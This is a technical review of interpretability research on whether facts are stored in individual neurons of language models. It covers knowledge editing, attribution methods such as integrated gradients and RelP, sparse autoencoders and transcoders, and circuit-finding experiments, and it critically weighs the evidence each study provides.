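Earlier evaluations mostly checked whether an edit still held when the prompt was simply reworded. Yao and colleagues added questions that depend on the edited fact. If an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should name Boston, not Dublin, as the city where he studied. Editing methods passed about 90% of the rewording tests but only about 50% of the tests with dependent questions.

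Niu and colleagues added two more requirements. An edit should still hold when the fact is expressed with a synonym, so if it changes the philosopher Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, the model should also output that he is a linguist. The edit should also hold in reverse, so if it changes the capital of Canada to Rome, the model should complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada".

| Model | Edited prompt | Synonymous statement | Reversed statement |
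|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96–100% | 52% | 24–25% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 100% | 58% | 33–34% |

The reversal figures probably make the edits look worse than they are. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", which Niu and colleagues count as a failure. But Rome is the capital of Italy, and nobody edited that fact. The same problem arises whenever the new answer is already associated with something else, because the old association competes with the one the test requires.

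The synonym result doesn't have this problem. After one edit, GPT-2 XL answered that a lawyer treats a toothache, but it still answered that a dentist treats "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The strength of this conclusion depends on what counts as knowledge. If knowledge has to hold across synonyms and inferences, an association between particular words doesn't qualify. Someone who counts any association that produces the right answer as a stored fact can accept all the results and say that the model stores "toothache" and "tooth pain" separately. On either view, these edits changed something narrower than what a person would call a fact.

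### Neurons tied to the question

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues found that for many facts, different wordings led to sets of neurons that overlapped less than a fixed threshold. When an algorithm instead chose the threshold that best divided the facts into two groups, 59% of facts fell below it in GPT-2, 79% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b.

Chen and colleagues propose a replacement called query localization. They suggest that each query, meaning one wording of a question, has its own knowledge neurons, and that attention selects the right ones when the model processes the query.

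To test the first half, they suppressed and strengthened different groups of neurons and measured the effect on the answer to one query. For facts with little overlap, the neurons found for that query had a large effect, and all the neurons found for other wordings had a much smaller one. The neurons common to all the other wordings had the least effect, but this was nearly inevitable because these facts have hardly any such neurons. The comparison with all the neurons found for the other wordings is more informative because that group isn't small.

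For the second half, they found columns in the attention matrices with high total scores and suppressed them. A column contains the attention that one token position receives from all the others. Suppressing these columns lowered the activations of the query's knowledge neurons and the probability of the answer, but changed the activations of other neurons little.

This experiment shows that the neurons depend on attention, as any neuron at the last position must if it responds to "Ireland". It does not show whether attention selects among several stored copies of a fact. The intervention was also broad. If the published scaling factor of 0.3 applies to the threshold, as the formula implies, a column counts as high once it receives 30% of the average attention.

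Chen and colleagues then used their proposal to choose better neurons for editing. They gave each neuron a new score, equal to 0.7 times its average score over all wordings minus 0.3 times the standard deviation. A neuron that scores 0.03 for each of four wordings gets 0.021, while one that scores 0.12 for one wording and zero for the others has the same average but gets only 0.005. The table gives their results for erasing facts with little overlap. Carry-over is how well the erasure works on other wordings, where 1 is best, and perplexity is the increase in perplexity on ordinary text.

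| Neurons erased | GPT-2, carry-over | GPT-2, perplexity | LLaMA3-8b, carry-over | LLaMA3-8b, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for one wording | 0.09 | +6% | 0.04 | +5% |
| Found for any wording | 0.60 | +202% | 0.40 | +105% |
| Steady score across wordings | 0.40 | +10% | 0.30 | +9% |

Chen and colleagues present the last row as support for query localization, but it fits the older thesis at least as well. If changing neurons with steady scores can erase a fact under many wordings without much damage elsewhere, then the wordings share some neurons. The original search may have missed them because a neuron with moderate scores can fall below the cut-off for every wording. This argument is weaker because the new method used all the wordings to choose the neurons, including those on which the researchers then measured carry-over. Testing on wordings left out of the selection would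 be fairer.

### Spare copies

Low overlap might also mean that a model can express a fact in several ways. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies "degenerate" knowledge neurons, a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. A fact has degenerate neurons if several separate sets of neurons can each express it alone and the model fails to express it only when all the sets are suppressed.

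The researchers looked for such sets in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b by selecting knowledge neurons with integrated gradients, then grouping those with strong connections to each other. They kept groups that stayed together over a wide range of distance thresholds and gave the answer a high enough probability when activated. The grouping step suits an ordinary layered network better than a transformer, because it measures the distance between neurons several layers apart by the shortest path through the neurons in between, although the residual stream connects those layers directly.

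The researchers suppressed some of a fact's sets and then all of them. In GPT-2, suppressing only some lowered the probability of the answer by 9.3% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. If each set made its own fixed contribution to the probability, suppressing some would have lowered it by about 28% on average, half the full effect, because every selection of sets has a complement and the effects of the two would add up to the full effect. Suppressing all the pairs of neurons found by the group's earlier method lowered the probability by only 0.9%.

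For facts with two sets of neurons, probability fell by 7.9% when one set was suppressed and by 53% when both were. This gap could arise even if the sets aren't spare copies of each other and only add to the same logit. Probability hardly changes near 1, so suppressing one set may have little effect. These falls can be compared with what addition would predict from two starting probabilities.

| Two sets adding equally to the answer's logit | One suppressed | Both suppressed |
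|---|---|---|
| Answer starts at 99% | −9% | −53% |
| Answer starts at 1% | −31% | −53% |

For addition alone to explain the result, GPT-2 would therefore have to be almost certain of its answers. That seems unlikely, since the larger GPT2-large gave correct answers an average probability of only 7.1% in Yu and Ananiadou's experiments. The sets are probably redundant to some degree, and repeating the test with logit differences would settle whether they are. The experiment can't measure how common redundancy is, because the method keeps only groups that can express the fact alone.

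This kind of redundancy means that ablating a single neuron, or applying integrated gradients while varying only that neuron, underestimates how much it matters. Varying a whole layer together reveals redundant copies within that layer, but not those in other layers, which stay active throughout. Some redundant neurons may therefore be missing from the list Chen and colleagues started with.

They also fine-tuned the models to see where new facts are stored. The weights that changed most overlapped heavily with the degenerate neurons, and training only those neurons was enough for the models to learn new facts without forgetting old ones. This bears on storage more directly than ablation does, because it concerns changes to weights. But some overlap is expected, because the training gradient for a neuron's output vector is proportional to the neuron's activation, and a neuron also needs a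 substantial activation to get a high attribution score. A model may also store new facts in different places from old ones.

### Is the best place to edit where the fact is?

Dai and colleagues edited the neurons they had found and took the changed answers as evidence for their search method. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, object that this test is incomplete because it doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation signal is stronger, or whether editing elsewhere would work just as well.

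They investigated this using causal tracing, the method that Meng and colleagues had used to choose a layer for ROME. It begins with a prompt the model answers correctly, such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again, but replaces the outputs of a few adjacent layers at one token with those from the original run. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that returns:

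$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If restoring some layers brings the probability back to 0.462, the effect is 0.5, and those layers evidently carry information about the answer.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. ROME usually edits layer 6, but many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact, they used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers and compared the edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

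These figures are less decisive than they look. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so scores varied little within most layers. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. Hase and colleagues' broader experiments are better evidence. They covered four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing the correct answer and making it more probable. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, so tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

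An edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute, because all layers add to the same residual stream. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer already stored the fact.

Hase and colleagues did not compute gradient scores, but they got similar results when they localised facts by setting representations to zero. Integrated gradients along a joint path gives scores that add up to the effect of zeroing a layer's neurons, so a layer's total gradient score is unlikely to be a much better guide to where an edit will work. Because they studied layers rather than individual neurons, their experiments don't settle whether high-scoring neurons within one layer are better targets than their neighbours.

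A successful edit may not show that a neuron stored the fact, since adding a new word's embedding to the output vector of any active neuron should promote that word, whatever the neuron did before. The effect of erasure does depend on what the neuron did before, because zeroing its output vector removes whatever that vector contributed.

### Reading one layer by itself

The last layer of the smallest GPT-2 is a case where high scores and storage seem to come apart. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh identifies 27 neurons there that he regards as controlling how the layer adjusts predictions. On average, 7.3 of the 20 neurons with the highest attribution scores for a prompt belonged to this group, about 40 times as many as chance would produce. (The paper gives the ratio as 36.5, which is actually the percentage of the 20.)

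He also checked whether the layer's other neurons contain the answers. For each of 160 factual prompts, he added up these neurons' output vectors, weighted by their activations and starting with the largest, and looked at which words the sum promoted. The correct word reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. It ranked first for "300,000 km per", where few words other than "second" fit, but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for a prompt about France.

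Balogh concludes that attribution identifies influence rather than storage, and that knowledge reaches the last layer from attention. His evidence is fairly good for the last layer of one small model, but it has little bearing on earlier layers. He cites a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues, which found that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers. The answer may already be in the residual stream by the last layer, with little left to retrieve.

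### Neurons for people and places

The best recent evidence for the importance of single neurons comes from a search without gradients. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or organisation. They gave the model varied prompts about the same entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded each neuron's activation at the end of the name. They expressed each activation as a number $z$ of standard deviations from the neuron's average on general prompts, and ranked neurons by

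$$\frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

A neuron that averages 10 scores 100 if its spread is 1 and 20 if its spread is 5. Ranking by raw activation failed in earlier studies, but this score removes the advantage of neurons that are highly active on every prompt.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for 99% of 200 well-known entities was in one of the first six layers. The researchers then multiplied each neuron's activation by a negative number. With a factor of −3 on the top neuron for Barack Obama, the model's recall of facts about him fell to 12% of its normal level on their scale, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 99.6%. They found a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 neurons. They call this evidence that the neurons are necessary, which is too strong. A neuron at −3 times its usual value writes the reverse of its usual vector into the residual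 stream, whereas a silenced neuron writes nothing. The reversed vector could block recall even if the model can recall the facts without the neuron.

In the opposite and more impressive test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at that position to an average over many entities, and switched on one neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable tokens.

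| Vector at "X" | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average entity | 1.8% |
| Average entity, another entity's neuron switched on | 1.8% |
| Average entity, matching neuron switched on | 63.3% |

This test includes a control that most studies of knowledge neurons lack, another entity's neuron, and the difference between the two is very large. However, the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result look better. A single neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities. In case studies, the neuron that ranked first for Obama's name also ranked first for most misspellings of it, and the researchers report similar results for acronyms and for names in other languages. These results are hard to explain if the neurons respond only to particular tokens.

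Yona and colleagues tested seven models and found candidate neurons in the early layers of all of them, but intervening on these neurons had weaker and less consistent effects outside Qwen2.5-7B. They don't claim that every entity has such a neuron.

The result also supports a different claim from the knowledge neuron thesis. A neuron for Ireland would help with the country's capital, currency and president, so suppressing it should damage all three answers. Dai and colleagues wanted neurons that affect one fact but not others. An entity cell seems to represent who or what the prompt is about, and later layers may use this information to produce the answers. Dai and colleagues couldn't have found these cells, because they scored neurons only at the blank, not at the name.

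### What a revised thesis would have to predict

Defenders of the thesis can fairly point out that suppressing the selected neurons lowers the probability of the right answer much more than suppressing random neurons does, and that editing them sometimes changes the answer. The facts must also be in the weights somewhere, since a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" doesn't contain the answer. The critics' results are evidence against a small, fixed set of neurons for each fact, but they are compatible with storage spread over many neurons or with several partial copies. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) states this position in its title. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues for analysing features, which are patterns across many neurons, instead of individual neurons.

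Redefining storage can make the claim that a fact is stored in particular neurons impossible to refute. If a fact's location is whatever set of neurons the model uses for a given wording, then any search that finds influential neurons has found the fact, and "stored" means no more than "influential". To test the claim that storage depends on the query, researchers need to predict which neurons the model will use for a new wording before they run the search on it. To test the claim that storage is distributed, they need to predict that an edit based on some wordings will carry over to others, including synonyms and questions that depend on the fact, and that an equally large edit to equally active neurons with low scores will not.

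## Are single neurons a good unit, and does a different backward pass find better ones?

Predicting which neurons a model will use for a new prompt is easier if each neuron has a single function, but many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, as the LLaVA neuron for both doughnuts and carrots does. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an attempt to label about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote short explanations that captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. That figure also depends on how well GPT-4 writes explanations, since a neuron whose single function is hard to put into words would fail too.

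One proposed reason that a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts is that models need to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Four neurons can represent four concepts if each concept has its own neuron. If each concept instead activates a different pair of neurons, the same four can represent six concepts, because there are six possible pairs. This works as long as two concepts rarely occur together. Each neuron then responds to three unrelated concepts.

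This doesn't make attribution scores wrong, because a score estimates what a neuron contributes on a given prompt, whatever it does on others. It does make them harder to interpret. A description of what usually activates a neuron may have nothing to do with why it scored highly for "Dublin". And if each concept is spread over many neurons, the list of neurons behind an answer may be too long to read. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, gave this as a reason to expect intractably large circuits. (A circuit is a small set of internal units, with the connections between them, that is supposed to account for a behaviour.)

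### Features instead of neurons

Many researchers therefore replaced neurons with learned features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a vector $x$ of activations as a sum of feature directions $d_j$. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

$$z = g(Wx), \qquad x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $g$ is a simple nonlinearity and $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. There are more features than numbers in $x$, but training forces most of them to be inactive on any input. In the four-neuron example, an SAE could learn six features, one for each pair, and activate only one at a time.

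A transcoder has a similar structure, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, so its features approximate the computation and not just the result. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward layers. Researchers can then build a replacement model that uses these predictions in place of every feed-forward layer (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

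The early evidence favoured SAE features over neurons. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) confirmed an earlier result on Pythia-70M, a small language model. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's ability to match a verb to its subject, whereas roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

Features have drawbacks too. Someone has to train the extra network, and its reconstruction is never exact. The difference between $x$ and the reconstruction has no interpretation, but the model may still depend on it. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed these error terms from the residual stream, performance collapsed. Removing them from the attention and feed-forward layers reduced it less.

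Arora and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the comparison was also unfair to neurons. They change both the unit and the backward pass, and conclude that neurons then give circuits as small as those built from SAE features.

### Measuring a circuit

The comparison uses two measures. Let $D$ be the average logit difference, for instance between "are" and "is" after "The parents". $D(M)$ is its value in the intact model, $D(\varnothing)$ its value when every candidate unit has its mean activation, and $D(C)$ its value when only the units outside circuit $C$ do. $D(M \setminus C)$ is the reverse case, with only the circuit's own units at their means. Then

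$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{D(C)-D(\varnothing)}{D(M)-D(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{D(M\setminus C)-D(\varnothing)}{D(M)-D(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Invented figures for two circuits show why both are needed.

| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 5 | 5 |
| All units ablated | 1 | 1 |
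| Only the circuit active | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Only the circuit ablated | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Faithfulness | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Completeness | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Either circuit alone can produce most of the behaviour. But removing circuit 2 has little effect, because other units can do the same thing, so it would be misleading to present circuit 2 as the mechanism behind the behaviour. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that faithfulness can also exceed 1 when the ablated neurons, on balance, pushed the output away from the answer.

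### Before or after the output matrix

Arora and colleagues say earlier studies compared features with the wrong kind of neuron. Those studies used the individual numbers in a feed-forward layer's output vector, not the activations that the output matrix combines into that vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, each feed-forward layer has 14,336 of these activations and an output of 4,096 numbers.

Both sets of units divide up the same total. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output $o = \sum_i m_i v_i$, then

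$$\sum_i m_i\,(v_i\cdot g) = o \cdot g = \sum_d o_d\, g_d.$$

The left side sums gradient times activation over the neurons, and the right side sums it over the coordinates of the output. They differ in how evenly the total is spread. Suppose one neuron raises the logit difference by 2 and its output vector has entries of similar size in all 4,096 coordinates. Its effect is a single score of 2 on the left, but on the right it is divided into 4,096 scores that average about 0.0005, so a circuit needs many coordinates to capture it.

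On the verb task, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates at similar faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues found roughly the same factor in Gemma-2-2B. They explain that the nonlinearity makes the activations a privileged basis, unlike the output coordinates. The distribution of scores fits this explanation, with more extreme values among activations than in the other representations they tested.

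The factor of 100 shows that output coordinates are a poor unit, but neurons may still be worse than features. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits in Llama still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

### RelP, step by step

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with RelP (relevance patching), which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also developed at the same time. RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats some quantities as constants in the backward pass.

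1. Run the model on the prompt and, if there is a contrasting prompt, on that too. Record all the activations.
2. Freeze the normalisation. The model divides the residual stream by its overall size before each layer, and RelP treats the divisor as a fixed number.
3. Freeze the gate. The nonlinearity in Llama's feed-forward layers computes $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as fixed.
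4. Freeze the attention weights, which determine how much each position takes from every other position.
5. Halve the gradient wherever a gated layer multiplies two results computed from the same input.
6. Run one backward pass from the logit difference, then multiply each neuron's modified gradient by the difference between its activation and the baseline.

Freezing the divisor in the normalisation step makes the attribution scores add up to the output. For example, normalising the vector (3, 4) divides it by its root mean square, about 3.54, so the first number becomes 0.85. For that output, ordinary gradient times activation gives the first number a score of 0.54 and the second −0.54. These cancel because scaling the whole vector doesn't change the result, so the vector appears to have contributed nothing. With the divisor frozen, the scores are 0.85 and 0.

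Halving solves a different problem, which is that gradient times activation counts a product twice, once for each factor. Halving corrects this and gives the same scores as integrated gradients when both factors move from zero together. Without it, every gated layer on a path would double the path's contribution, so ten such layers would inflate it 1,024-fold.

Freezing the gate also gives the same result as integrated gradients for that function taken alone. At $x=1$ the function's value is 0.73 and its slope is 0.93. Freezing the gate replaces that slope with 0.73, the average slope between 0 and 1. RelP thus corrects for curvature one operation at a time, without the intermediate points that integrated gradients uses. But average slopes don't generally obey the chain rule, so correct scores for each operation don't guarantee that the final score equals a neuron's effect in the whole model.

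Arora and colleagues prove that RelP scores add up to the total when the baseline is zero. The proof doesn't extend to contrasting prompts, because the frozen quantities come from the original prompt and would have different values on the other one. RelP also freezes attention, so if a neuron's main effect is to make a later attention head attend to "Ireland", the neuron's score leaves that effect out.

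Because of these approximations, RelP has to be judged by how well it predicts the effects of interventions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". They compared its scores with the effects of patching in activations from a sentence with the roles swapped. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching with ordinary gradients. RelP was more accurate across eight models, although the gains for attention outputs were smaller. These correlations were for the outputs of whole layers, so they don't show how accurate RelP is for individual neurons.

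The advantage may also depend on the task. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. In Arora and colleagues' table, RelP and a version of attribution patching with ordinary gradients both have an average error of 0.08 on this benchmark, although they call RelP the best method. Two versions of integrated gradients that score connections averaged 0.10 and 0.16.

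### Choosing the verb in Llama

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and four sentence templates. In one, the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". The contrasting prompt changes "secretaries" to "secretary", so the correct verb becomes "has" even though the nearest noun is plural. For each template, Arora and colleagues scored units on 300 pairs of prompts, built circuits from the highest-scoring ones, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs. They ran all the final tests on the original model, without RelP's changes.

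RelP matched or beat 10-step integrated gradients in almost every comparison while using one backward pass instead of ten. It helped most with neurons, where the older method had done worst. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which put them level with SAE features. RelP improved results only slightly for SAEs on feed-forward outputs and didn't improve them for SAEs on the residual stream.

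With a zero baseline instead of contrasting prompts, neurons again gave smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. But the output was still the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, so the researchers had to know what the wrong answer would be.

Arora and colleagues' count of 200 treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. One neuron for plural subjects, for example, appears at three positions in the "secretaries" circuit. Counting this way makes the result more impressive, because a sentence of five words and a start marker has about 2.8 million candidate units. However, the attention layers still run normally, and all the other neurons keep their average activations. If those averages come from the same templates, they already contain whatever the sentences have in common, such as the need for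 a verb. The 200 units are enough to choose between singular and plural but not to write the sentence on their own.

Some neurons in the circuit are easier to interpret than others. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 has high positive activations on plural nouns in several languages. Neuron 11158 in layer 30 has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues describe the two signs separately because a neuron in a gated layer can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for this choice, but each of them may do unrelated things elsewhere.

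The connections are less sparse. A circuit built starting from the top 1,000 neurons needs about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. RelP did better here than integrated gradients, but a diagram with 100,000 connections is too large for a person to read.

It's also unclear how far the result contradicts the older one on Pythia-70M. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP on that model too and still found neurons far behind features, so changing the backward pass alone isn't enough to make neurons match them. The choice of unit most likely explains the difference between the results. But Pythia-70M is also much smaller and has no gated layers, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have made neurons sparser.

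### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tested a question that requires two steps: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already used cross-layer transcoders to trace this process in one of their Claude models, and had found separate groups of features for the steps.

Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a zero baseline and the sum of the five highest logits as the output. They kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum, which left 257. They picked 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched those from the earlier study. They then multiplied each group's activations by a separately chosen factor between −4 and 4.

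| Group | Neurons | Subjects in their descriptions | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | capitals, including Washington, D.C. | yes |
| State | 6 | states, statehood | no |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; places in Texas | yes |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | yes, to capitals of other states |
| Say a capital | 4 | "capital" | yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | for one neuron, words ending in "un" | yes |

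The "Texas" result is the best evidence for an intermediate step. If the model went straight from Dallas to Austin, we would not expect suppressing two neurons to produce another state's capital. The "state" group's high scores show that it contributes to the five logits together, but not that it helps the model choose between them. The word "state" may also be unnecessary, since Texas and the request for a capital are enough to determine the answer "Austin".

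The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons (9%) because their descriptions fitted a known explanation, and the other 234 may do things that don't fit it. Multiplying activations by −4 can also produce values the model never has in ordinary use, and the researchers don't report steering random groups of equally active neurons for comparison. They had also removed 12 neurons by hand from all of these circuits because they were active on every dataset and at many positions. This is sensible if the aim is to find neurons specific to the task, but it means that the attribution method alone didn't produce the list of 257.

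In a gentler and broader experiment, Arora and colleagues varied the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about different cities. The description of this neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. In most cases, varying its activation changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Because the same neuron affects answers for different states, it matters for the relation between states and capitals rather than for any one fact, such as Austin being the capital of Texas. Testing whether it is specific to capitals would require other questions, such as what the largest city is in the state containing Dallas.

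### What the descriptions miss

The descriptions come from a language model that Choi and colleagues trained in 2024 to explain Llama's neurons. It generated 20 explanations for each neuron, and a second model selected the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. A good explanation describes how the neuron behaves on text in general rather than what it does for a particular task.

In arithmetic, for example, Arora and colleagues traced circuits for all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution score depended on the last digit of the answer. The score of neuron 10677 in layer 21 almost perfectly separates sums ending in 1 from other sums. When a random problem from each group is compared, the one ending in 1 has the higher score 99.9% of the time. The neuron contributes 2.4% of the output on sums ending in 1 and 0.04% on the others. Yet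 its description for that sign concerns the word "and" before lists. A neuron for sums ending in 7 has a description about years in discussions of US presidents.

Searching through many neurons for any that fit can produce false positives, so the researchers also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. They found none for 3, 7 and 9, which have no connection with decimal digits. This good control makes the last-digit neurons much more convincing than their descriptions would suggest.

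Some tasks have no such key neuron. On questions about opposites in nine languages, the researchers found neurons for particular languages, for words such as "hot", and for properties such as temperature, but no single neuron for the idea of an opposite.

### Grouping neurons automatically

*ADAG*, the follow-up by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), automates the steps the researchers had done by hand. For every prompt, it computes two lists of numbers for each neuron in a circuit. The first records how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second records how much the neuron contributed to each of the top logits. Both come from gradients, so they include effects that pass through other layers.

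This goes further than the usual practice of looking at the text around a neuron's highest activations and the words its output vector promotes. In a random sample of Llama's neurons, the eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect the output at later positions. The layer 0 neuron that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier position more than half of the time.

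ADAG then compares neurons by the harmonic mean of their similarities on the two lists, treating negative similarities as zero. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same tokens but push the answer in opposite directions get zero, so they rarely end up in the same group. A clustering algorithm forms the groups, but a researcher chooses how many.

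With 64 groups on the state-capital questions, no pair within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under standard clustering methods. But the groups aren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score was 0.19, on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and around 0 means overlapping ones.

To test them, the researchers set each group's activations to zero for the Dallas question, which Llama normally answers with "Austin" at 96.5%.

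| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| First token of a capital city | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| Dallas and Texas | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| Neurons working against southern capitals | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |
| Most other groups | little effect |

These results are better evidence than those from the hand-picked groups because setting neurons to zero is less extreme than multiplying them by −4, the algorithm formed the groups without using the expected explanation, and the many groups with little effect serve as a rough control. The results also show how much the earlier findings may have depended on strong steering, since setting the neurons for Dallas and Texas to zero still leaves "Austin" as the most probable answer. The same method found groups that affected how often Llama gave harmful medical advice.

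In the last step, language models describe each group, and other models predict the group's scores from the description. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas circuit, the average correlation between predicted and true input scores was 0.774 with machine descriptions and 0.779 with a human expert's. For output scores, the machine descriptions did better, at 0.812 against 0.648. But the machine result is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same measure used for the comparison, so it doesn't show that machine descriptions would do better with one attempt each.

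### Features that are really neurons

Work on learned features has since supported the argument for neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looked for features that closely match a single neuron. In an SAE with 262,144 features, trained on the feed-forward outputs of one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only 4.39% of the features did, but they accounted for 19.2% of the feature activations. The paper reports the same pattern in transcoders.

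The neuron-like features were also far more reproducible. When the researchers trained a second SAE that differed only in its random starting values, 83.4% of the neuron-like features appeared again, compared with 1.2% of the others. About three quarters of all the features that recurred were neuron-like. A feature that the model really uses should not depend on the random start of a separate network, so this is a serious problem for most of the remaining features. This doesn't show that neurons are sufficient, because the features that don't resemble any neuron still made up about four fifths of the activity. Two SAEs could also divide the same information into different features, so a feature that doesn't recur could still be useful.

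*Sparse Transformer* uses a model designed so that each feed-forward output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The vectors learned by a transcoder had a 52.6% higher average cosine similarity to the true ones than those learned by an SAE. Transcoders may therefore be a stronger alternative to neurons than SAEs are, but Arora and colleagues did not include them in the verb experiment, which compared neurons with SAEs. They in turn criticize the cross-layer transcoder study for testing neurons only by selecting the most active ones, not by tracing them with gradients.

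Another option is to change the model instead of the unit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After they removed the parts that a task didn't need, the remaining neurons often corresponded to natural concepts and had connections that were easy to interpret. Training models this way makes their neurons a better unit, but it can't separate the concepts that neurons already mix in an existing model such as Llama.

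## When do gradient rankings fail, and what can replace them?

If integrated gradients (IG) gives a neuron a score of 1 for "Dublin", it doesn't follow that raising the neuron's activation a little would make "Dublin" more likely. The same is true of any other unit a researcher might score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for questions of this kind, a large class of methods that includes IG can do no better than guessing.

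### The same score for opposite behaviour

The theorem is about a model's inputs, such as pixels or a loan applicant's income. It also applies to neurons if we treat a layer's activations as the inputs to the rest of the network.

Three functions of a single activation show the problem. The actual activation is 2 and the baseline is 0. Each function is linear between the values in the table and keeps the same slope beyond 2.

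| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

With only one variable, any method whose scores must add up to the total change in output has to give a score equal to the output at 2 minus the output at 0. Every such method therefore gives all three functions a score of 1. Yet raising the activation slightly from 2 raises the output of A, lowers that of C and leaves that of B unchanged. The score can also change when the behaviour near 2 stays the same. If A started at −4 instead of 0, for example, its score would be 5.

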